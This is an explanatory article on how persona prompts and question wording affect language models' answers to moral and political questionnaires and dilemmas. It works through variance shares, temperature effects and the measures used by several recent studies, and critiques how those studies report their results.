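# Small and framing-sensitive effects of persona prompts on language models' moral judgments

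## What a persona prompt is and how moral judgments are measured in language models

A large language model generates text by computing a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), picking a token, adding it to the text and repeating. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude work the same way, after further training in following instructions. Each answer depends on all the text before it, so changing that text can change the answer. A persona prompt is text that instructs a model to answer as a described person or character. For example, a user may describe a 70-year-old Polish farmer and ask whether abortion is wrong, hoping for the answer such a farmer would give. Rewording the question or reordering the answer options can also have the unwanted effect of changing the answer. Since about 2022, researchers have measured how personas and these changes in framing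 affect models' moral and political judgments, mostly with questionnaires and dilemmas that psychologists and pollsters wrote for people.

### A persona prompt and the claim behind it

In *Inertia in Moral and Value Judgments of Large Language Models*, Lee, Lee and Cho (2024) used a typical persona prompt, proposing a role-play and telling the model to think from the described person's perspective. In one version, this person is a Black Muslim man born in Macao in 1991 who now lives in Italy. He is divorced with children, has an income of 10 out of 10, has only early childhood education, and runs a farm full-time. The prompt then gives a questionnaire item about how relevant it is, when he decides whether something is right or wrong, whether someone suffered emotionally. The model must choose one of six lettered answers, from "not at all relevant" (A) to "extremely relevant" (F).

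The model should reply with only that letter, but it often writes a sentence or a paragraph containing the letter. The three researchers therefore used a second model, Claude 3 Haiku, to extract the chosen option from each reply. One of them checked 89 extractions by hand. Of the replies checked, Haiku had read all those to this questionnaire correctly and about 95% of those to a second one. The team then converted the letters to numbers from 0 to 5. They also measured each model's default leaning, which is its pattern of answers to the same items when no persona is assigned.

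Lee and colleagues created the farmer from Macao by drawing each attribute at random from lists based on the World Values Survey, a large international opinion survey, with every value in a list equally likely. Comparing a model's answers to the same questions across 200 such personas measures the persona effect, which is how much the answers change when only the persona changes. This comparison can't measure human fidelity, meaning how closely the answers match those of the real people described, because there are no human answers to compare them with. Measuring fidelity requires personas that describe people or groups whose answers are on record.

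Other prompts are shorter, or describe something other than demographics. Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment*, gave the model one attribute at a time ("are a man", "have a PhD") and told it to mirror that persona's knowledge and abilities. Their 14 personas form seven contrasting pairs, so any difference within a pair comes from that attribute. *Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning* (2026) uses both single attributes and combinations of three, such as a 25-year-old Caucasian man. Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025), in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, used 100 one-line characters from a published collection, including a traditionalist who wants Christmas kept to December and a diehard fan of the Istanbul football club Galatasaray. Prompts can also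 present the same fact in different ways. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, gave a person's political party, for example, as the answer to an earlier survey question, as a line of free-text biography, or as an instruction to pretend to be a member.

All these prompts assume that a model told to be a certain person will judge as that person would, and will keep doing so. Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, used a prompt that comes close to stating this assumption. It gave the model an age, a gender and residence in Germany, and told it to answer every statement "as this person would". The first part of the assumption is about fidelity to humans. The second is about stability, since a value that someone holds should survive a rewording of the question. A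 model can have one property without the other. It might consistently judge like a caricature, or match real German pensioners on one phrasing and not on the next.

Researchers who simulate surveys rely on the claim most openly. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) describes how to do this for Moldova by turning Moldovan respondents' World Values Survey answers into personas, having the model predict an answer for each, and averaging the predictions. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues, 2026) lists further uses, including "digital twins" of individual respondents, market research on what people would pay, and trials of web pages on simulated visitors. Some developers now also use personas in place of the people whose preferences and feedback train new models. Survey simulation can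 tolerate some error about individuals as long as the errors cancel in the average. Role-play, where a model keeps up a character through a conversation, needs more consistency but less accuracy, since the character may be invented.

The most demanding use, so far only proposed by some people who work on AI safety, is to let a model's imitation of a trusted person act in that person's place, for instance by approving or vetoing another system's plans faster than any human could read them. The imitation would have to be right about that one person's judgment on questions nobody has yet asked them, so an accurate average would not help. It would also have to give the same verdict however a plan is worded.

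### Questionnaires and dilemmas

The item about emotional suffering comes from the Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ), a 30-item survey built on a theory by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and colleagues. *Remapping the foundations of morality* summarises the theory as holding that moral judgment grows out of five universal concerns, or foundations, that evolved because they help people cooperate: harm, fairness, loyalty to one's group, authority and purity. For half the items, respondents rate how relevant a consideration is to right and wrong; for the other half, they rate their agreement with a statement. *Moral foundations of pro-choice and pro-life women* gives examples of these statements: men and women have different roles to play in society (authority), and people should not do disgusting things even if no one is harmed (purity). Each foundation's score is the average of its six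 items. Costa and colleagues put one item in each prompt so that earlier questions could not influence later answers. The five scores are only a rough summary, even for people. *Remapping the foundations of morality* tested the existing statistical models of how the 30 items group together and found that they fit people's answers poorly.

The Portrait Values Questionnaire is less direct. Respondents read short portraits of people's aims and rate, on a six-point scale, how much they resemble each person. The revised version, which *Value incoherence precedes value change* describes, has 57 items for 19 narrow values, which researchers combine into ten broad ones such as tradition, security, power and benevolence. Some respondents give high ratings to everything, so researchers subtract each respondent's average rating from their scores. A negative score for power therefore means that power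 matters less to the respondent than other values do, but it doesn't show whether power matters to them at all. Lee and colleagues reworded the portraits as statements about "you" and applied the same subtraction to the MFQ.

Dilemmas, unlike ratings of this kind, make the respondent give something up. In the classic trolley problem, a runaway tram will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. The Moral Machine, an online experiment that Edmond Awad and colleagues published in 2018, moved the choice to a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. In one scenario, reproduced in *Modeling of moral decisions with deep learning*, the car kills its passengers if it swerves and the pedestrians if it stays on course. The experiment drew 1.3 million respondents from 233 countries and territories and offered each 13 such scenarios, according to *Normative uncertainty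 and societal preferences*. Researchers can compare a model's answers with this large set of human ones.

Kim and colleagues generated 10,000 scenarios of this type as text and scored the choices on nine dimensions. Eight concern who survives: humans or pets, more people or fewer, the young or the old, women or men, the fit or the overweight, people of high or low status, pedestrians or passengers, and the law-abiding or lawbreakers. The ninth is whether the car acts or does nothing. The score for each is an average marginal component effect, the difference between the probabilities of sparing the two sides with the other features held constant. If a model spared the young in 70% of the relevant choices and the old in 30%, its score for age would be 0.4. Zero means no overall preference, and a change of sign means the model now favours the other side.

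People who ask a model for advice are more likely to describe conflicts over weddings or unpaid loans than runaway cars. To study such everyday conflicts, researchers use posts from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole", where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. *Mapping Topics in 100,000 Real-life Moral Dilemmas* (2022) took its collection from this forum. Commenters choose among five verdicts: the writer is at fault, the other party is, both are, neither is, or the post gives too little information to judge. The prompt in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) defines the same five verdicts and asks the model to choose one and explain it in a paragraph. The dataset behind *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) contains 22,451 posts from the second half of 2024, a period the researchers chose so that the posts could not have been in the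 training data of the GPT models they tested. They kept only the two most common verdicts and recorded how far commenters agreed, from 0.5 for an even split to 1 for unanimity. The posts are weaker than constructed dilemmas in one respect, because each gives only one party's side of the story.

Political questionnaires are the last kind of measure. The Political Compass Test has 62 one-sentence propositions, such as "all authority should be questioned", and four answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024, *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*). A weighted sum of the answers places the respondent on two axes, economic left to right and libertarian to authoritarian. The test is a forced choice, meaning that it has no neutral answer and the model must pick one of the listed options even if it would otherwise have taken no side. The test also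 doesn't include data on how particular groups of people answer. Santurkar and colleagues' set of 1,498 questions, taken from polls by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, does include the answers of 60 demographic groups in the United States.

### Sampling, next-token probabilities and temperature

A model can reply differently each time it is asked the same question, and one way to estimate the range of replies is to ask repeatedly. Costa and colleagues put each of the 30 MFQ items to each of their 100 personas ten times, which took 30,000 requests per model, and calculated the average and spread of the ratings. Repeated sampling works with any model and any form of answer, including a verdict that follows a page of reasoning. But it takes many requests, and the estimates are noisy. If a model picks an option 55% of the time, an estimate of that share from ten replies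 has a standard error of about 16 percentage points.

The other way is to read the probabilities directly. Some providers disclose, for the next position in the text, the scores that the model has computed for the likeliest tokens. If the prompt requires a reply that opens with a digit from 0 to 5, the scores of those six digits contain the whole distribution of ratings, and one request is enough. With z<sub>n</sub> as the score of digit n, its probability is

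p<sub>n</sub> = exp(z<sub>n</sub>/T) / [exp(z<sub>0</sub>/T) + exp(z<sub>1</sub>/T) + … + exp(z<sub>5</sub>/T)]

and the expected rating is the sum of each digit times its probability. Santurkar and colleagues did the same with the letters of the answer options, set the option to refuse aside, and rescaled the rest to add up to one. The method has blind spots. OpenAI's interface discloses only the 20 likeliest tokens, so Costa and colleagues had to assign any missing digit the lowest score on the list. Some models also open with a phrase like "As a…" before they reach the number, and a reading of the first token does not capture an answer that depends on reasoning the model has yet to write.

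T in the formula is the temperature, which controls how far the model's choices can stray from the most likely token. At 1, the model uses its computed probabilities unchanged. Lower values widen the gaps between options, and at zero the model always picks the most likely token. A researcher who samples answers has to set the temperature beforehand, and at zero the repeated samples should all be the same. If the scores are disclosed, the researcher can calculate the distribution for any temperature afterwards.

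Temperature can shrink or inflate persona effects. Suppose that at temperature 1 one persona leads a model to choose "yes" 55% of the time and another 90%, a gap of 35 points. At 0.1 the formula gives 88% and nearly 100%, a gap of 12 points, and at zero both personas always answer "yes". Now suppose the two shares are 45% and 55%. The gap of 10 points grows to 76 at temperature 0.1, and at zero the two personas always give opposite answers. Published studies use temperatures from 0 to 1. Röttger and colleagues used zero, Costa and colleagues used 0.1 for their main benchmark, and Kim and colleagues ran OpenAI's GPT models at 1 and Meta's Llama 2 at 0.4. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes 0.7 as the usual compromise in survey simulation between reproducible answers and varied ones. Two studies can therefore give the same persona to the same model and report effects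 of different size. They can also report different variance shares for the persona, meaning the fraction of all variation in the answers that is associated with it.

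## What it means to say that personas explain little variance

Variance measures how spread out a set of answers is, as the average squared distance of the answers from their mean. A factor explains 10% of the variance if knowing it removes 10% of the squared error made by always guessing the mean. Researchers often repeat that personas explain less than 10% of the variance in subjective judgments. This claim can refer to three different quantities, and in the same study, one can be large and another close to zero.

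The claim that personas explain little variance can refer to three quantities. The first is the variance in human answers that people's attributes explain, or how well someone's age, sex, religion or income predicts their answer. It involves no language model. The second is the variance in a model's answers that the persona prompt explains. It compares the persona's effect with everything else that changes those answers, and it requires no human answers. (Lee and colleagues use entropy and divergence to measure this effect instead of a variance share.) The third is the variance in human answers that a persona-prompted model explains. The researcher describes a real person to the model and checks how well the model's answer predicts that person's own, so this quantity measures human fidelity.

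Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, measured all three on the same questions. They described 14,000 respondents to the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries, to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. Each description gave 31 attributes, made up of the person's country, nine facts about their circumstances and 21 ratings of their personal values. The models then answered 15 questions on matters such as trust, immigration and obedience. The same regression on these attributes predicted 19% of the variance in the people's answers, 70% in Gemini's and 73% in GPT-5-mini's. Yet the correlation between a model's answer and that of the person it was imitating averaged only 0.28 for Gemini and 0.26 for GPT-5-mini. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance explained, so the models explained roughly 7 or 8% of the variance in human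 answers. Personas in this study therefore explain 19%, about 70% or about 7% of the variance, depending on which quantity one means.

The models' answers were so predictable because they followed a few attributes very closely, especially a value that resembled the question. On personal responsibility for climate change, for example, the rating for "caring for nature and the environment" accounted for 62% of the attributes' power to predict GPT-5-mini's answers, compared with 25% for the people's answers.

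### Where the "under 10%" figure comes from

The figure comes from Hu and Collier's *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations* (2024), and it describes people. Hu and Collier call the attributes of human raters "persona variables", which makes the figure easy to misread as one about prompts. They gathered ten datasets in which several people had rated each text for something subjective, such as toxicity or politeness, and whose creators had kept every individual rating along with some information about the rater. For each dataset they fitted a regression of this form:

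rating<sub>ij</sub> = b<sub>0</sub> + b · x<sub>i</sub> + t<sub>j</sub> + e<sub>ij</sub>

Here x<sub>i</sub> stands for the attributes of rater i, t<sub>j</sub> is an offset for text j, and e<sub>ij</sub> is what remains. Some texts are ruder than others, and without the offset this difference would mix with the differences between raters. This is a mixed-effects regression. It estimates each coefficient in b as a fixed effect, but treats the text offsets as random draws from a normal distribution and estimates only how widely they spread.

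The regression divides the variance of the ratings into a part for the attributes (V<sub>x</sub>), a part for the texts (V<sub>t</sub>) and a residual (V<sub>e</sub>). Two shares follow from it, which Johnson (2014) explains in *Extension of Nakagawa & Schielzeth's R2GLMM to random slopes models*:

marginal R² = V<sub>x</sub> / (V<sub>x</sub> + V<sub>t</sub> + V<sub>e</sub>)

conditional R² = (V<sub>x</sub> + V<sub>t</sub>) / (V<sub>x</sub> + V<sub>t</sub> + V<sub>e</sub>)

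Marginal R² is the share of variance explained by the fixed effects, here the raters' attributes. Conditional R² adds the share explained by the random effects, here the texts. In the dataset on the politeness of emails, for instance, marginal R² is 0.014 and conditional R² is 0.454, so the raters' attributes explain 1.4% of the variance and the choice of email explains 44%. Neither explains the remaining 55%.

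| What people judged | Texts | What researchers knew about the raters | Marginal R² | Conditional R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity of comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan | 106,035 | demographics, views, habits | 0.106 | 0.349 |
| Social acceptability of conduct described on Reddit | 9,740 | demographics | 0.097 | 0.432 |
| Irony in online replies | 2,994 | demographics | 0.091 | 0.289 |
| Toxicity of tweets | 626 | demographics, views | 0.045 | 0.611 |
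| Sentiment of tweets | 14,071 | demographics, views | 0.036 | 0.329 |
| Social bias in online posts | 35,504 | demographics | 0.031 | 0.758 |
| Offensiveness of Reddit comments | 1,500 | demographics | 0.029 | 0.319 |
| Toxicity of tweets, rated by volunteers | 299 | demographics | 0.017 | 0.432 |
| Politeness of emails | 3,718 | demographics | 0.014 | 0.454 |
| Social acceptability, rated by volunteers | 291 | demographics | 0.005 | 0.513 |
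| US presidential vote, 2012 | one question | demographics, views, habits | 0.719 | none |

Hu and Collier write that personas explain 1.4% to 10.6% of the variance in the ten datasets, but their table also has a row at 0.5%. The figure is under 10% for nine of the ten datasets. The two rows on social acceptability come closest to moral judgment, and they differ by a factor of about twenty. The 9.7% comes from paid raters, mostly in the United States, and the 0.5% from volunteers in 87 countries about whom the dataset holds little personal information. The 0.5% is low partly because attributes that nobody recorded can't explain any variance.

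For comparison, the table includes the presidential vote, using data from 2,728 participants in the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey of voters. Everyone answered the same question, so the regression needs no text offset. The attributes explain 72% of the variance. Hu and Collier suggest that political polarisation has made American votes predictable, whereas the hatefulness of a tweet leaves more room for personal interpretation. They treat all these figures as a weak baseline because their regression adds up the influence of each attribute separately, so it misses cases where, say, age matters more for religious people than for others. Some of the unexplained variance may come from personality or moral beliefs that the datasets don't record, and some from experiences that would be hard to record.

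### How much of human variance a persona-prompted model explains

Hu and Collier then tested whether models could use the raters' attributes. They took 600 ratings from each of four datasets (two on toxicity, one on irony and one on politeness) and asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and four open models with 70 billion parameters to predict them, once with the rater's attributes in the prompt and once without. They scored the predictions by how much of the variance in the human ratings they explained. With all six models pooled, adding the attributes raised this share by 6 percentage points on the smaller toxicity dataset and 1 on irony, but lowered it by 1 on the larger toxicity dataset and 2 on politeness. The average error on the three five-point scales fell by 0.05 to 0.22 points. GPT-4 was the best model overall, but adding the attributes lowered its share on three of the four datasets.

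The largest single gain, on the smaller toxicity dataset, looks suspicious. The attributes raised the share for Meta's Llama 2 from 17% to 40%, though they explained only 3% of the variance in the human ratings. The gain is very unlikely to have come from knowing more about the raters. Hu and Collier describe the Llama 2 models as arguably too sensitive to the attributes.

Prompting with attributes helped most when raters disagreed often but only slightly, with ratings such as 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3. When raters largely agreed, the models already predicted the consensus without attributes. When ratings ranged from 0 to 4, a correct prediction would have required a large shift from the model's default leaning, which the attributes rarely produced.

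The more favourable result, which people quote as 81%, comes from the election survey. Hu and Collier picked 21 of its questions and 600 respondents, and described each respondent with either of two sets of attributes, which gave 42 combinations of question and attribute set. For each combination, they calculated how much of the variance in human answers a regression on the attributes explained, and how much the model's predictions explained. The two shares tended to rise together. The 70-billion-parameter version of Tulu 2, an open model, was preference-tuned, meaning trained further on judgments of which answers are better. It explained about 81% as much variance as the regression did. On same-sex marriage, for example, the attributes explained 33% of the variance in people's answers, so a model performing at that rate would explain about 27%. In one sentence of their introduction, Hu and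 Collier write that models explain "up to 81% of variance found in human responses", which leaves out the regression and makes the result sound about three times as good in this example.

The regression had an advantage because it learned from the human answers, which Tulu 2 never saw. No model did better than the regression on any combination. Where the attributes explained less than 10% of the variance, the model often explained none of it. Most of the rating datasets fall in that range, and Hu and Collier conclude that persona prompts cannot reliably simulate different perspectives in such tasks.

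All of these models date from 2023. Later work has extended the analysis in two directions, the first of which concerns people. Hu and Collier (2025), in *iNews*, asked 291 people in the United Kingdom how strongly news posts on Facebook affected them, and recorded far more about each person than the earlier rating datasets did, including trust in the media, personality and emotional habits. These 47 variables explained 15% of the variance in the ratings, more than in any of the earlier datasets. When the regression used each rater's identity in place of the 47 variables, the total for text and rater rose only from 29% to 32%. So a regression that identifies each rater, but gives each one a single offset for all posts, still leaves about two-thirds of the variance unexplained.

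The second direction is to test newer models against simple predictions from demographics, and the models have mostly done worse. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) compared four models with a lookup based only on a person's demographic group. On questions from the US General Social Survey, the lookup predicted 58.9% of individual answers correctly. The best model tied with it, and a logistic regression reached 62.2%. On questions about values from the World Values Survey, every model scored 14 to 22 percentage points below the lookup when asked for a single answer. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) compared people within the same country on 42 questions from the European Social Survey. Five attributes, including age, income and left-right position, had a median correlation of 0.21 with people's answers. The persona-prompted model averaged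 0.027, and for Alibaba's Qwen the correlation was negative on 11 questions. Longer descriptions do not seem to close the gap. In *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026), GPT-5 and other recent models given full personas recovered only 2 to 4 percentage points of the human variance that remains after subtracting each question's average.

Other studies have reported large gains from personas. Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues (2026), in *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models*, propose that the gains depend on the question. The model needs persona details to tell people apart when they are divided, but if most people give the same answer, the model's default probably matches it already and added details can only push the model away from it. This agrees with Hu and Collier's finding that personas helped little where raters agreed. But Fröhling and colleagues also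 cite studies of text rating in which models reproduced human judgments better when people agreed more.

### Two personas and two wordings

The same arithmetic applies to a model's own answers, with personas in place of raters. Suppose a researcher asks a model many times whether an act is acceptable, using two personas and two wordings of the question, and records how often the model approves. These numbers are invented to show the calculation:

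| | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona A | 0.72 | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| Persona B | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| Average | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

The overall average approval rate is 0.50. Wording 1 averages 0.15 above it and wording 2 averages 0.15 below. Persona A averages 0.02 above it and persona B 0.02 below. If the wording and persona effects added up, persona A under wording 1 would approve at a rate of 0.50 + 0.15 + 0.02 = 0.67. The actual rate is 0.72, which leaves 0.05 unexplained. The leftover is also 0.05 for persona B under wording 2, and it is −0.05 for the other two combinations. These leftovers are the interaction, which arises because the persona effect differs between the wordings.

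To turn the effects into variance shares, the researcher squares each one and adds up the squares over the four cells:

- wording: 4 × 0.15² = 0.0900
- interaction: 4 × 0.05² = 0.0100
- persona: 4 × 0.02² = 0.0016

The total is 0.1016. Wording takes 89% of it, the interaction 10% and the persona 2% (the rounded figures add up to 101).

This model's personas affect how often it approves, but the direction of the effect depends on the wording. Persona A approves 14 points more often than persona B under wording 1 and 6 points less often under wording 2. The persona's share of the variance is only 2% because it comes from the average of these two gaps, +4 points. The reversal shows up in the interaction, whose share is about six times the persona's. A study that reports only the persona's share would hide this effect.

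The shares also depend on whether the researcher analyses approval rates or individual answers. The calculation above uses the four approval rates. If the researcher instead analyses each yes or no, chance variation between replies to the same prompt accounts for 90% of the variance. Wording then explains 9%, the interaction 1% and the persona 0.2%, although the approval rates have not changed. Temperature also affects the shares, because it changes how much replies to the same prompt vary.

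### Why the share depends on the design

The persona's share is a fraction of the total variance, and the researcher's choices determine much of that total. If the researcher in the example had used only wording 1, the persona would have explained 100% of the variance in the approval rates. Adding more varied wordings lowers the persona's share, as does adding both questions that nearly everyone answers one way and questions that nearly everyone answers the opposite way. Neither addition changes the persona's effect on any of the original questions.

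The choice of personas matters just as much. In *Stable Personas*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) told seven models to be a person with low, moderate or high symptoms of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), then gave them a self-report ADHD scale that runs from 0 to 36. The three personas' average scores were 1.2, 18.5 and 29.0. The persona explained 92.3% of the variance, and the format of the persona prompt explained 0.5%. In *The Unsampled Truth*, however, Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) gave 13 small open models five ready-made personas, with five versions each of the persona's wording, the instruction, the questionnaire item and the symbols for the answer options. On many items of a personality questionnaire, these superficial changes together explained more of the variation than the choice of persona did.

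The two studies differ in both their models and their tasks. A prompt that describes someone's ADHD symptoms nearly contains the answers to an ADHD questionnaire. Schwager and colleagues acknowledge that their personas may reveal too little about personality to determine the answers, and that the size of their effects depends on which variants they chose. Moral questionnaires could fall anywhere between these cases. Describing a persona as a devout traditionalist largely determines its answers to questions about tradition, while giving its age and income provides very little information about those answers.

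A persona can explain a large share of the variance in a model's answers and still have a small effect if the answers barely vary. When Suchecki and Florès asked the models how interested their personas were in politics, GPT-5-mini chose "quite interested" 89% of the time. The personas' attributes explained 41% of the little variance in its answers, compared with about 21% of the variance in people's answers. To account for this, Suchecki and Florès also divided the variance that the personas produced by the total variance of the human answers. By this measure, GPT-5-mini's personas produced only 5% of the human variance on political interest. On whether children should learn obedience, they produced 122%, so the personas alone made the model's answers vary more than people's answers did.

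Conversely, a persona can have a large effect while explaining a small share of the variance. Suppose that 57% of replies from one persona approve of a policy and 43% of replies from another do. Changing the persona turns a majority in favour into a majority against, but it explains only 2% of the variance in the individual replies. With 1,000 replies from each persona, the standard error of the gap is about 2 percentage points, so chance would almost never produce a gap of 14. The effect is important for simulating a poll, where only the percentages matter, but knowing the persona is nearly useless for predicting a single reply.

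The 0.5% of variance attributed to prompt format in the ADHD study doesn't reflect differences of this kind. For the persona with moderate symptoms, a prompt written in sentences produced an average score of 21.1, while a prompt that gave the same traits as ratings from 1 to 7 produced 15.1. That gap is a sixth of the scale. For the persona with severe symptoms, the ratings produced the higher score, 30.1 against 28.2. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues fitted a regression with no interaction term, so the format's share covers only shifts common to all personas. The reversal is part of the unexplained 6.8%, along with chance differences between runs.

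## Moral judgments under randomly drawn personas

Researchers can measure how much a persona matters by drawing many personas at random, asking each the same moral questions and seeing how widely the answers vary. Two studies did this with the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, and their numerical results differ less than their conclusions suggest. Lee and colleagues found what they call inertia, meaning that the models' answers stayed near the same point whichever persona they were given, especially on harm and fairness. Costa and colleagues found that a model's moral profile shifts from one character to the next, in some cases by more than two points on a scale from 0 to 5.

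### Two hundred demographic personas

Lee and colleagues tested three versions of Anthropic's Claude 3 (Opus, Sonnet and Haiku), OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo, and two sizes of Meta's Llama 3. They gave each model 200 random personas for the MFQ and 200 for the Portrait Values Questionnaire. They published the results at a conference in July 2026 but collected the answers between April and June 2024, so the results describe models that are now several generations old.

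On average, about 60% of the answers chose the same one of the six options, with the share ranging from around 40% to more than 95%. Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o strongly agreed in more than 90% of their answers that hurting a defenceless animal is one of the worst things a person could do. Only about half of the answers endorsed the statement that all children need to learn respect for authority.

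Concentrated answers are evidence of inertia only if the people described would have disagreed more with one another, which can't be checked without human answers. Most people of any religion or income may well condemn cruelty to animals, so a model that gave 200 personas the same answer to an item about it could be right about nearly all of them.

Lee and colleagues drew two more sets of 200 personas to check that their results did not depend on the particular personas in the first set. For every model, the results from the different sets correlated at about 0.99, and they take this to mean that the bias lies in the models and not in the personas. But the sets contain different personas, so the correlation can only compare averages, and averages over 200 random draws from the same lists will nearly always agree, however much the individual personas differ. Lee and colleagues also report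 that the variance of the scores falls as they add personas. They read this as a sign of stable tendencies in the models, but any average becomes steadier as its sample grows.

Lee and colleagues ranked the values by the importance each model gave them, once without a persona and once averaged over personas. The two rankings correlated at 0.90 to 0.98, so a model's average priorities across many personas are roughly the same as its priorities with no persona. Lee and colleagues also use this result to argue that the forced-choice format did not create the pattern. But both rankings came from forced choices, so comparing them can't show what the format contributed.

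### The Inertia Index and the steerability measure

To compare the foundations, Lee and colleagues defined two measures. The Inertia Index describes how concentrated the answers are. If p<sub>1</sub> to p<sub>6</sub> are the shares of answers that fall on the six options for a foundation, the entropy of the answers is

H = −(p<sub>1</sub> log<sub>2</sub> p<sub>1</sub> + … + p<sub>6</sub> log<sub>2</sub> p<sub>6</sub>)

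and the index is

I = 1 − H / log<sub>2</sub> 6

Entropy is zero when all answers are the same and highest, at log<sub>2</sub> 6 (about 2.58), when all six options are equally common. The index therefore runs from 0 for an even spread to 1 for identical answers. If 60% of the answers fall on one option and 20% on each of its neighbours, the index is 0.47.

The steerability measure compares the answers given with personas to the answers given without one. It is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which for two distributions P and Q with the average M is

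JSD = H(M) − [H(P) + H(Q)] / 2

The divergence is 0 when the distributions are identical and, with base-2 logarithms, 1 when they have no option in common. If a model always answers "very relevant" without a persona, but with personas answers "very relevant" 60% of the time and "extremely relevant" 40% of the time, the divergence is 0.24. A value near 0.24 can therefore mean that 40% of the answers moved by one step on the scale.

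Averaged over the seven models and three persona sets, the values for the MFQ were:

| Foundation | Inertia Index | Answers on the top two options | Divergence from the default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | 0.460 | 88.5% | 0.285 |
| Fairness | 0.499 | 90.6% | 0.288 |
| Loyalty | 0.201 | 68.1% | 0.470 |
| Authority | 0.186 | 66.0% | 0.476 |
| Purity | 0.166 | 61.9% | 0.432 |

Under personas, judgments about harm and fairness stayed concentrated and close to the default, while judgments about the other three foundations shifted further. Some persona attributes had much larger effects than others. On the second questionnaire, for example, a persona's religion changed answers about tradition a great deal, but its sex had almost no effect on any answers.

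The gap between these two groups of foundations appears in every model on the Inertia Index, but on the divergence it appears in only three of the six models whose values the paper prints (Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Opus). Lee and colleagues nonetheless state that it appears in every model. With GPT-4o, personas shifted answers about harm (0.463) slightly more than answers about authority (0.450). With GPT-3.5 Turbo, they shifted answers about fairness (0.478) much more than answers about purity (0.326). So the averages in the table hide considerable differences between models in which judgments a persona can move.

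The Inertia Index also combines the spread caused by personas with the spread caused by differences between items and by chance variation in a model's replies. It pools the six items that belong to a foundation, so it falls when a model answers the items differently, even if no persona changes any answer. A model that answered three purity items with "very relevant" and three with "not very relevant" for all 200 personas would score 0.61 instead of 1. All three sources of spread lower the index and may contribute to the low values for loyalty, authority and purity. Lee and colleagues' plots of single items show the same answer across most of 100 personas, which suggests that differences between items explain part of those low values.

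### The test of question order

A model may favour an option because of its place in the list, and Lee and colleagues raise this possibility about their own results. The check they ran shuffles something else, the order of the questionnaire's items. These are the scores they printed, each relative to the average over all items:

| Foundation | Original item order | Shuffled item order |
|---|---|---|
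| Harm | +0.60 | +0.14 |
| Fairness | −0.29 | +0.04 |
| Loyalty | −0.05 | −0.35 |
| Authority | −0.54 | −0.08 |
| Purity | +0.28 | +0.25 |

Lee and colleagues report a correlation of 0.77 between the two orders and treat the profile as stable, but the five pairs in the table give only 0.49. Fairness changes sign, and harm loses three-quarters of its lead. They don't specify what they computed the 0.77 over. It could come from the 30 individual items, which would give a different figure from the five foundations.

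The paper doesn't specify which model was checked either, and the scores match none of the seven models. In the main experiment, every model placed harm and fairness above average and the other three foundations below it, in every persona set. But in the original order of the check, fairness is below average and purity is above it.

Sample size may explain this. All five scores in the original order match whole multiples of 1/300 to the four decimals printed, as they would if each came from ten answers to each of 30 items. The main experiment collected 6,000 answers per model and persona set. If the check used only 300 per score, chance alone could move its scores by much more than 0.14, the largest gap between any one model's scores across persona sets.

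It is also unclear how item order could have any effect, since the prompts that Lee and colleagues print contain one item each. If they also sent the items separately in the check, the model never saw an order, so the differences between the columns are noise. If they sent the whole questionnaire at once, the order of the items moved the harm score by nearly half a point. Either way, the check provides no evidence about the order of the answer options.

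### One hundred characters, ten repeats

Costa and colleagues avoided pooling different items and separated the persona effect from chance. Each of their 15 models rated every item ten times under each of the 100 characters. For character p and item q, let m<sub>pq</sub> be the average of the ten ratings and s<sub>pq</sub> their standard deviation. They then defined:

moral susceptibility S = the standard deviation of m<sub>pq</sub> across the 100 characters, averaged over the 30 items

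moral robustness R = 1 / (the average of s<sub>pq</sub> over all characters and items)

Susceptibility is already in scale points. Robustness is not, but its inverse, 1/R, gives the typical spread of ten replies to an identical prompt. Converted in this way, their results are:

| Model | Spread across characters (S) | Spread across repeats (1/R) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.04 | 0.10 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0.92 | 0.30 |
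| GPT-4.1 Mini | 0.83 | 0.09 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.82 | 0.07 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.81 | 0.04 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.79 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4o | 0.79 | 0.10 |
| Grok 4 | 0.77 | 0.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.75 | 0.01 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.75 | 0.01 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 0.72 | 0.08 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.71 | 0.23 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.67 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 0.66 | 0.08 |

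If the ratings are roughly normally distributed, two characters picked at random differ by 0.75 to 1.2 points on the same item, or about one step on the scale. In every model, this is more than twice the spread from repeating the same prompt, so the character changes the answer by more than chance would.

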